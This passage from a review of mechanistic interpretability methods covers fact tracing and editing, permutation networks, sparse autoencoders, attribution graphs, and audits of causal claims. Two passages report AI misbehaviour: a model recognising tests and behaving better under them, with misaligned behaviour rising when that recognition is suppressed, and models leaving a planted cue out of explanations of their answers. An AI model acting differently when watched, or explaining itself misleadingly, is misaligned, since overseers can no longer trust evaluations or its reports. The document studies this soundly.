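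At layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict how far an edit raised the new answer's probability:

| What the regression used | Share of variation it accounted for |
|---|---|
| The tracing effect | 1.6% |
| The layer edited | 94.7% |
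| Both | 94.8% |

This result partly reflects how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict among the successful layers. Much of the 94.7% may come from the failures at the last layer. But tracing results were also unrelated to editing success on paraphrases and similar subjects, in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with other editing methods.

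Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that resembled tracing more closely, such as erasing or reinforcing a known fact. Tracing results were most clearly related to editing success when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same as the tracing experiment. Even then, tracing results explained only about 3 percentage points more of the variation in editing success than the choice of layer alone.

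They concluded that tracing measures where a run carries information about the fact, while editing measures where changing the weights can override it. An edit at one layer may override information that other layers add before or after it. This conclusion is closer to the original paper than it first seems, because Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. If so, edits should succeed at many layers, but their success can't confirm that a fact was stored at the layer someone edited.

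Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, took this further by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. In their example, the best edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as adjusting the full model. A researcher who edited only the supposed location would have seen the edit succeed without learning that random locations could work too.

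Later work has mostly limited the claim to regions rather than single layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, traced three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layers 16, 12 and 20. This is only one fact, but it illustrates why a single layer is too precise a target. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. With results averaged over layer windows, the correlation between tracing and editing success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in another, Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed with tracing in both models, so poor tracing probably doesn't explain the difference.

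Practice has changed less than one might expect from the argument. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose a separate range of layers to edit in each of six models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) also starts from tracing in Gemma-2-2B, but compares edits in eight ranges of layers on the same 1,000 facts. That comparison justifies an editing site better than tracing does. The tracing result still supports the claim that restoring middle-layer activations at the last subject token helps the model recover from noise, though Zhang and Nanda found that the height of the peak in recovery depends partly on the noise.

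### How small networks combine permutations

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. The 120 permutations of five objects form a group called S₅, in which combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Several researchers trained small networks with one hidden layer to take two permutations and predict the result of combining them.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that such networks work with matrices. In mathematics, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. On their account, the network does the following:

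1. It turns the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Its hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. It scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of the numbers on the diagonal.

Addition on a 12-hour clock is a simpler example. The matrix for hour k is a rotation by 30k degrees, and the score of a candidate answer c to a + b is 2 cos(30° × (a + b − c)), which is always highest for the right answer. For 5 + 9, the score is 2 when c is 2, because the angle is a full turn, and 1.73 when c is 3.

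For S₅, the formula in step 3, applied to only two representations, accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Using just this part of the logits lowered the loss on test data by 70%, which suggests that much of the rest was noise. The matrices that read the inputs contained almost nothing except the same two representations. Chughtai and colleagues found that ablating the parts their algorithm needed destroyed performance, while ablating the parts it treated as noise did not.

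Stander and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), gave a different account of the same kind of network. They described neurons that respond to whole sets of permutations, such as all those that send object 2 to place 4. These sets are cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside S₅. Each neuron is silent when the right answer is in its set and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside the set.

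A simplified version has one neuron for each of the 25 combinations of object and place. Each active neuron adds 1 to every answer outside its set, which contains the answers that send its object to its place. The right answer sends each of the five objects to one place, and the five neurons for those combinations are silent. The other 20 neurons each add 1 to the right answer, so it scores 20. A wrong answer that differs only by swapping two objects is in the sets of two active neurons, so it scores 18. Every other wrong answer scores less than 18.

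Both groups supported their accounts with interventions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the coset study's interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, in effect using it as a null model. The results went in the same direction as in the original study. The success of the original interventions was therefore weak evidence for the coset account, although their failure could have been strong evidence against it.

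They then applied a stricter standard, which required an explanation to help prove how accurate the network is. With S₅ there are only 14,400 possible inputs, so a computer can simply run them all. A good explanation should provide a shortcut:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each input, find the smallest possible lead of the right answer over the others in the idealised network.
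3. Find the largest amount by which the real network's scores could change that lead.
4. Count the inputs on which the lead is larger than the possible change.

If the lead is at least 5 and the change is at most 3, the real network must be right. If the change could be 8, the proof doesn't establish anything about that input, even if the network gets it right. Where the explanation leaves something open, the proof has to use the worst case.

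The proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0% for all 100 networks. Wu and colleagues did not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it never says how the hidden layer multiplies matrices. Their own explanation combines the two. In the main representation of S₅, each permutation becomes a matrix that shuffles five evenly spaced vectors, one for each object. The network has neurons for every pair of these vectors, b and b′, and scores a candidate z for inputs x and y as

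−Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · max(0, aᵀ(b − b′))

where a is a fixed vector and the sum covers all the pairs. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that leaves everything in place, so the first factor is just b · b′. This is largest when b and b′ are the same vector, but then the second factor is zero. The terms that could have lowered the right answer's score most therefore disappear. The score also depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so one run of the idealised network is enough to check every input.

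Using this explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. The proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running all the inputs. For roughly half the networks, the explanation gave no guarantee. In many of those, they found that the vector a varied between neurons or that some pairs of vectors were missing, so the explanation did not fit. They count this as a success for the method because all of these networks had passed the looser checks from both earlier studies.

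A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof may be a needlessly pessimistic translation of the informal explanation. They did show how the two earlier observations fit together. An input neuron that satisfies both descriptions must have the form in the new explanation, and neither description alone implies that form.

The new account also explained why networks in the earlier data learned one four-dimensional representation of S₅ much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit for the common representation needs 5² = 25 neurons, because that representation shuffles five vectors, while the smallest for the rarer one needs 10² = 100.

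In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this dispute to argue for continuous review of published work. They describe the two original accounts as partly correct but incomparable. "Partly correct" is fair, but "incomparable" seems too strong, because Wu and colleagues worked out exactly how the two properties are related. The remaining uncertainty is about the networks that none of the three explanations fully covers.

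### Whether SAE features are a model's basic units

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and found that people could interpret the features much more easily than the model's neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues extended the approach to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. When they set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to a very high value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

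These results suggested that SAEs might find the units in which a model computes. Lin and Liu list four assumptions behind that reading:

- the SAE recovers the model's own features and not some other way of dividing up the activations;
- the features do not break down into simpler ones;
- each feature stands for one concept;
- the dictionary contains every feature that matters causally.

Readable labels and strong steering effects do not test the first, second or fourth of these. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that a feature in a small dictionary can split into several narrower features in a larger one, so they did not treat any one dictionary as final.

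Leask and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tested the assumptions by training SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserting items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Inserting an item improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction if the item is new, and worsens it if the SAE already represents that item.

For example, suppose an activation is 3a + 2b, where a and b are perpendicular directions of length 1. If a small SAE has an item for a but not for b, it reconstructs 3a, with a squared error of 4. Adding the larger SAE's item for b, with its coefficient of 2, reduces the error to 0. Adding the larger SAE's item for a instead gives 6a, and the error rises to 13.

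Lin and Liu found that about a third of the larger dictionary's items were missing from the smaller one, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Leask and colleagues also trained a second SAE on the dictionary items and found that items from a larger dictionary could break down into combinations resembling those in a smaller one. A larger dictionary is therefore not simply a smaller one with more items, and its items need not be indivisible.

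Lin and Liu say that if no standard set of features exists, the set an SAE finds is arbitrary and researchers cannot justify attributing behaviour to single features. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Two thirds of the larger dictionary's features had counterparts in the smaller one, and researchers can still measure the effect of changing a particular feature. But the result undermines the inference from that effect to the claim that the feature is one of the model's own units.

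The share of features an SAE recovers can depend heavily on its settings. In one synthetic test that Lamsiyah and colleagues review, researchers built activations from 128 known features and trained a common type of SAE that uses a fixed number of items for each input. The SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 items per input, but only 23.4% with 50. Researchers can't check which setting is right for a language model because they don't know its true features.

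Lamsiyah and colleagues separate several claims that researchers had often treated as one, such as that a dictionary recovers the right features, that the features' labels are accurate, and that the features are useful for a task. They rate a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's mechanism. Stronger evidence also requires inputs that change only the relevant meaning, tests of other pathways, and a control for the SAE's reconstruction error.

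The last control matters because an SAE never reproduces an activation perfectly. Imagine an activation of 10 that the SAE reconstructs as 9, with one item contributing 2. If a researcher removes the item and inserts the new reconstruction, the activation falls to 7, but only 2 of the 3 points come from the item. Adding back the original error gives 8 and isolates the edit:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D is the dictionary and z and z′ are the coefficients before and after the edit. The new activation may still lie outside the natural distribution.

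The evidence that SAE features are useful is mixed. In a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards a chosen language, differences between average activations scored 84.5 and the equivalent SAE method scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. In some studies of text classification, SAE features looked better than the model's activations, but the advantage shrank when researchers gave the plain activations a comparable way of combining tokens. SAE features did no better than single coordinates at locating variables on *MIB*. Features from SAEs trained on random networks can also have plausible labels.

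By 2026, researchers could still defend using SAE features to describe and explore a model, and in some cases to control it. They could no longer defend the stronger claim that one dictionary lists the model's basic units, because the list changes with the SAE's size and settings.

### Tracing computations in production models

Anthropic next connected features into circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both papers present attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt.

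The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, but a transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does, predicting the layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. To build a graph, the researchers:

1. replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, which gives a "replacement model";
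2. run the original model on the prompt and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong;
3. fix the attention weights and the rescaling of the stream at their values from that run;
4. calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to other features and to the output;
5. remove the features and connections that matter least.

The corrections in steps 2 and 3 guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence for the graph. Without the corrections, the best replacement for a smaller research model had the same most likely next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Even a replacement that matched every time could compute its outputs differently, so the researchers treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

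In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". If the model takes this intermediate step, changing the Texas features should change the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and inserted features for California from another prompt, the original model answered "Sacramento".

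The swap is good evidence for the intermediate step, because if the model had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, the swap would be unlikely to make it output California's capital. It does not show that the graph includes every route to the answer. The researchers also sometimes suppress features by setting them to negative multiples of their usual values. These features are never negative on ordinary inputs, so the interventions may have the problem that Grant and colleagues studied, in which an unnatural activation affects the output by an unusual route.

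Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. That fraction is their own judgement, not a measured rate of correct explanations. The method also fixes the attention weights, so a graph doesn't show how the model computes them. On a task like Mary and John, which depends largely on attending to the right name, this missing computation could be the most important part.

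Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess models before release. According to the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), the company's report on the model's capabilities and safety, the model often recognised that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. The researchers identified directions associated with this recognition and suppressed them during test scenarios, using random directions for comparison. In some scenarios, suppressing the test-related directions increased misaligned behaviour.

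This supports the worry that recognising tests made the model look somewhat safer than it was. Comparing against random directions controls for the general disturbance that steering causes, but not for other meanings the chosen directions carry. A direction that separates tests from real conversations may also encode suspicion of anything artificial, or general caution, and removing caution could increase bad behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these directions do than of how the model would behave if it simply believed a scenario was real.

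### What changed the claims

| Original claim | Test that did the most work | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Middle MLP layers store facts, and tracing locates them | Comparing tracing with edits, fact by fact and at other layers | Narrowed to where a run carries the information |
| Networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices, or by using cosets | Proofs of accuracy, and the same interventions on a network where the coset account could not hold | Both observations about neurons confirmed, both algorithms found incomplete |
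| SAE features are the model's basic units | Comparing dictionaries of different sizes | Given up as a general claim, while features remain in use as tools |
| Attribution graphs show how Claude reaches an answer | Interventions on the original model | Supported for particular steps on selected prompts |

In the first two cases, the original results still stood after later tests, but researchers found that similar interventions also worked where the claim gave no reason to expect it, at other layers or in a network that lacked the proposed mechanism. For SAE features, the decisive comparison involved no intervention on the model's behaviour.

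Attribution graphs have had less of this kind of testing. The Dallas experiment tested a specific prediction that could have failed, which a successful edit at one layer does not do. A test closer to those in the other cases would be to build rival graphs for the same prompt, perhaps from transcoders of different sizes, and look for interventions where the graphs predict different results.

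## Audits of published papers and proposed reporting rules

Later researchers narrowed the claims about stored facts and SAE features by testing conditions that those claims had always depended on. In a May 2026 preprint, Lin and Liu argue that authors should state such conditions when they publish, and audit how often they do.

### What Lin and Liu counted

The audit began with ten papers, including work by Wang, Conmy, Bricken, Templeton, Makelov, Canby and their colleagues. One coder searched each paper and answered four questions about it. Two coders then answered the same questions about 30 papers, without seeing each other's answers.

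| Question | Answers for the ten papers | Agreement on the 30 papers (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim, and does it give a basis for it? | 2 explicit claims without a basis, 8 implicit claims | 0.56 |
| Does the main text state identification assumptions? | 0 in a dedicated section, 6 in part, 4 not at all | 0.26 |
| Does the paper include a test that could have proved the claim false? | 0 yes, 3 in part, 7 no | 0.52 |
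| Does a validation score take the place of identification assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no | 0.43 |

Cohen's kappa, κ, measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders agreed on 57% of the papers for the question about assumptions. The reported κ was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed on about 42% of the papers by chance, since (0.57 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26.

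Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers had a section on identification assumptions, and that 19 to 26 treated a validation score as causal support. The count is 19 if every disagreement between the coders is resolved in the paper's favour, and 26 if every one is resolved against it. Even on the lower count, all six SAE papers and all three causal-abstraction papers did so, compared with two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu attribute the difference to the published work on patching illusions.

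The zero in 30 is weak evidence because the coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They could not have found a section in the main text. Only the zero in ten rests on a search of the papers themselves, and Lin and Liu chose those ten deliberately, so the result can't be generalized to the field. Reading only abstracts also affects the count of substitutions, because a paper may report a faithfulness score in its abstract and discuss the score's assumptions in the main text.

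In a further check on the 30 papers, a new set of disclosure labels agreed with the settled labels barely more than chance would predict (κ = 0.08). Lin and Liu see the coders' disagreement as support for their case, since coders would easily spot a clearly stated assumption. That may be part of the reason, but an unclear coding rule or abstracts too short to judge would produce the same disagreement.

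### Mistakes about the audited papers

Several of Lin and Liu's descriptions don't match the papers they describe. They write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads, but the indirect-object circuit has 26. They write that Bricken and colleagues found their features in GPT-2, but that work used a one-layer transformer. They also write that Bricken and colleagues assumed their features could not be broken down further, but that group had reported features splitting in larger dictionaries.

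Lin and Liu's treatment of Wang and colleagues is the most serious problem because it affects the coding. They coded the paper "no" on whether it ran tests that could have proved its claim false, but its completeness tests could have counted against the circuit, and the hardest of them did. Lin and Liu also complain that the paper "never engaged with" a concern about parallel pathways, but Makelov and colleagues raised that concern only after the paper was published. Wang and colleagues had already reported one kind of parallel pathway, the backup heads.

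This reduces confidence in the count of substitutions, which depends on a careful reading of what each paper tested. It does not change the finding that the ten papers lack a dedicated section.

### Validation and identification

Even if the counts are shaky, Lin and Liu are right to separate validation from identification. They give an example of the gap between the two for each main method:

| Method | Usual score | What may be wrong despite a good score |
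|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The effect may run through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with SAE features | Change in behaviour | The dictionary may be only one of several ways to divide up the activations |
| DAS | Interchange intervention accuracy | The search may have found an alignment that the network does not normally use |
| Probing followed by ablation | Effect of the ablation | A null result may mean that the concept is spread over many places, not that it is absent |

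They separate validation metrics from tests of assumptions too sharply, though. They list completeness as a validation metric, but a completeness test bears directly on the assumption that a circuit contains all the causal pathways. A metric tests an assumption if its score would get worse were the assumption false. Omitting a second pathway from a circuit can worsen its completeness without worsening its faithfulness.

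### Five requirements, applied to one head

Lin and Liu propose five rules for papers that make causal claims. They use the whole indirect-object circuit as their example, but a smaller claim shows more clearly what the rules would change. Suppose a paper claims that name mover head 9.9 in GPT-2 small increases the model's preference for the right name by 2.575. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this effect when they restored the head in runs on prompts with unrelated names.

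1. The abstract must state whether the claim is causal or only about association. This one is causal.
2. If it is causal, the abstract must name the identification strategy. Here it is activation patching between each prompt and one with three unrelated names.
3. The main text must have a numbered section of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each. This claim needs at least three: the head has the same effect whatever the other heads are doing, the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, and the logit difference reflects the choice between the names.
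4. For each core assumption, the authors must provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusion would change if the assumption were false, or a statement of what finding would count against it. They could test the assumption about the other heads by corrupting head 9.9 in a clean run. They could look for a dormant pathway by holding later neurons within their normal ranges, and check the metric by reporting each name's logit separately.
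5. The authors must discuss what remains of the conclusion if an assumption fails. Corrupting head 9.9 in the clean run lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, so its effect does depend on the other heads. The paper could still claim that the head can restore much of the preference when the other heads have lost the names. It could not claim that the model normally depends on the head to that extent.

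Most of the benefit comes from the fourth rule, and only if the authors choose to run a test. They can comply by stating what finding would count against the assumption, without looking for it. They could then publish 2.575 as the head's effect without running the experiment that gave 0.294, though readers would know which experiment to run.

### Naming the explanations that remain

Joshi and colleagues want authors to specify the estimand, the class of interventions, and the equivalence class, which is the set of explanations that the evidence cannot distinguish. For head 9.9, the estimand is the mean change in the logit difference, and the interventions replace the head's activations with those from prompts with unrelated names. The equivalence class includes the explanations that the head copies the name directly to the output and that it causes a later head to copy it. Path patching can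 distinguish these two, so a researcher who lists them can see which experiment to run next.

Their analogy is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at or weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Likewise, what a researcher can identify in a network depends on which interventions are available.

How far the researcher needs to narrow the set depends on the purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a classifier needs only a representation that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering needs the right subspace for a concept, while editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual elements within that subspace. Matching the requirement to the purpose is more helpful than Lin and Liu's rules for someone who wants to use a result, because a finding that is too ambiguous for one purpose can be good enough for another.

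Joshi and colleagues also audited 186 claims in 50 papers. They used Pearl's three levels of causal question to compare each claim's wording with its method. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level than the method supports, as when a paper reports a probe's accuracy by saying that the model "encodes" a concept. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space does not explain the mismatch.

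A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made the original annotations under human oversight, and seven models, including Opus, repeated them with a fixed prompt. Their agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56 by Krippendorff's alpha, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. With the fixed prompt, Opus found a mismatch in only 41.9% of claims. Some of the mismatches also depend on a strict reading of ordinary English. The annotators counted "the circuit" as a claim that no other circuit exists, and treated "may encode" as the same as "encodes". Leaving out the cases that rested only on conventional phrases reduced the original mismatch rate to 47.0%.

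The checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to authors also conflicts with their own annotation rules. The rules place "encodes" at the counterfactual level, but the checklist treats it as a claim about association. An author who trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept would therefore pass the checklist and be marked down by two levels in the audit. Joshi and colleagues also classify interchange interventions as interventional in the annotation rules but counterfactual in the checklist. Authors will need clearer definitions before they can follow the proposed vocabulary.

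Joshi and colleagues say their figures measure how readers might misunderstand a paper, not whether its findings are reliable. The two audits therefore don't estimate how many published claims are wrong.

### A control for the particular variable

If a general rule only requires authors to state what would count against their claim, they must work out what that is themselves. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), a single-author preprint, gives specific controls for claims that a model uses the real cause of its answer when it explains that answer.

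The experimenter plants a known cause by beginning each multiple-choice question with a sentence saying that a domain expert chose a certain option, which is always wrong. In three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested attributed them to the cue at most 1.8% of the time, and the fourth did so 6.4% of the time. Three kinds of result could seem to show that a model uses the cue internally but leaves it out of its explanation.

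| Result | Explanation that has nothing to do with the cue | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for any text | Patch other components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation run | Any foreign activation would do so | Copy from a run with a different cue, or from neutral text of the same length |
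| A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | The information is there, but the model doesn't use it | Fit a direction in the same way after shuffling the cue labels |

The measure of interest is the difference between the real intervention and its control:

specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

In the most striking case, a direction predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with matching geometry. Many studies would have run no further controls, but a direction fitted to shuffled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. Most of the effect therefore came from the fitting procedure and the place of intervention, not from which option the cue had named.

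The control still leaves 24% to 39% of the effect unexplained. Eftekharizadeh classifies the model's use of the cue as "not established". The model may still use the cue, since another direction or layer might have given a clearer result. The fourth model passed the control on one measure, but this result is hard to interpret because the real and control edits differed in size, and changing the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer.

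Eftekharizadeh also fixed the method and decision rule before examining the test data, and analysed each test set once. This protects against trying interventions until one works, a practice that a list of assumptions or a control on the final result would not reveal.

### Grading each claim separately

One experiment can support several claims to different degrees. In their October 2026 survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim about an SAE feature:

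| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description of the feature is right | A label based on selected active examples | It predicts activity on unseen texts | It also survives near misses and distinguishes the feature from similar ones |
| The feature is useful for prediction | A correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, with checks for confounding and leaked data |
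| The feature is part of the model's mechanism | Activity alongside other features, or a change in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Changes of meaning alone, a control for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature gives control over a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, and tests of robustness and persistence |

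Suppose a researcher uses a feature to steer a model towards polite answers. The steering beats a matched prompting baseline on varied requests, and the researcher finds no lasting side effects. This is strong evidence that the feature can control politeness, but only moderate evidence that the model uses it when it is polite without steering. Lin and Liu's scheme would give the whole paper one label for substitution, which would hide this difference.

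The grades are specific to SAEs, but most of the third row would also work for attention heads or learned directions. The grades are less useful for deciding between two explanations that are both in the "stronger" column. Joshi and colleagues' list of remaining explanations would help more with that.

### Review after publication

These rules apply when authors write a paper, but many of the tests that changed earlier claims came years later. At the ACL conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed replications, criticisms and partial results at any time. Much of this material already exists in forum comments and chat servers, where newcomers are unlikely to find it. For example, Lan and colleagues cite a forum comment that reports a causal-scrubbing test of the indirect-object circuit. The test recovered only fractions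 of the original logit difference, and the commenter was unsure how to interpret them.

The platform would link each claim to the evidence it depends on, down to a single plot. If someone found a fault in that evidence, readers following the claim would get a warning. Users would also debate guidelines on public pages and revise them as the evidence changed.

In a hypothetical example, researchers study a model that flags possible heart attacks. They patch components and report how much each one raises the probability of the label "urgent". Auditors reproduce the main plots and find the prompts and baselines sound. When they recalculate the results as a logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or a negative one. Rerunning the study's code would have reproduced the misleading result, which is a good reason to check methods as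 well as code.

Lan and colleagues also suggest that language models could do some of the auditing. In their demonstration, a model checks a written account of an indirect-object circuit against ten criteria, and the account passes eight, including sufficiency, necessity and robustness. But the tool only checks whether the text presents evidence for each criterion. It could not discover that a necessity test used badly chosen prompts, the kind of error that the human auditors in the heart-attack example found.

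### Should usefulness be the test?

Some researchers would judge interpretability mainly by what it achieves. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now works on problems it considers important for safety and measures progress with proxy tasks, concrete tests chosen because success would suggest progress on the real goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning.

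The team's experience with SAEs is the best argument for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and improved their reconstruction scores, but *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how hard it was to tell what a better score meant. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

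Joshi and colleagues use similar failures to argue the opposite. They say that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the proxy task but fail at the real goal. They think researchers could have predicted the failure on unfamiliar data by analyzing identifiability, but they concede that nobody has yet shown such predictions working in advance. The proxy task exposed the failure without any theory of identification.

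The pragmatic position is weaker when an intervention's result needs interpreting. The DeepMind team's leading example is Anthropic's steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. The result was useful as a warning, but treating 8% as the rate outside tests requires the identification assumption that the steering suppressed only the model's recognition of tests.

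In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues offer a checklist based on usefulness. Authors should name a problem and an audience, propose a specific action, carry it out in a realistic setting, and show that it beats ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning. They also argue that a successful application provides evidence that a finding reflects the model's real behaviour. But usefulness is a poor test of the explanation that inspired a tool, even though it is a good test of the tool itself. One of their examples of a well-validated application is model editing based on the idea that MLP layers store facts. Those edits work, but Hase and colleagues found that how well an edit worked at a layer had almost nothing to do with where tracing located the fact.

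In response to the engineering view, Lin and Liu say their rules cover only papers that use causal language, so a paper that describes a useful tool without such language is exempt. This is reasonable for a steering method presented without any claim about mechanism. But authors could also avoid the rules by deleting the word "causal" while leaving readers with the same impression.

### Too early, or too easy to fake

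Another objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. A 2022 rule requiring zero ablation would now look like a mistake. Lin and Liu reply that they prescribe no method or causal framework, and ask authors only to state what their experiments already assume. Lan and colleagues add that general techniques such as patching have lasted, and that a larger and more varied literature will be harder to organise later. The objection is stronger against rules about how to run an experiment than against rules about what to disclose, because a paper that states its assumptions remains useful after opinions about the best method change.

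The worry that authors will fill in checklists without thinking is harder to answer. Lin and Liu say that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from standard phrases, and they supply templates for each method. But even with a written rubric, their own coders often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. Reviewers would have to make a similar judgement, though with the full paper in front of them. Lan and colleagues warn against treating a completed checklist as proof of quality, and want the guidelines to remain open to challenge. An experiment could settle part of this, for example by testing whether readers of papers with disclosed assumptions better predict which findings will fail to replicate.

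### Adoption

In a preprint, Lin and Liu recommend that the main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, add the five requirements to their submission checklists. They do not report that any conference has done so. Lan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced approach to auditing, and that their own platform had not yet attracted users. Google DeepMind's team changed its working rules to adopt proxy tasks, but did not adopt the disclosure of identification assumptions.
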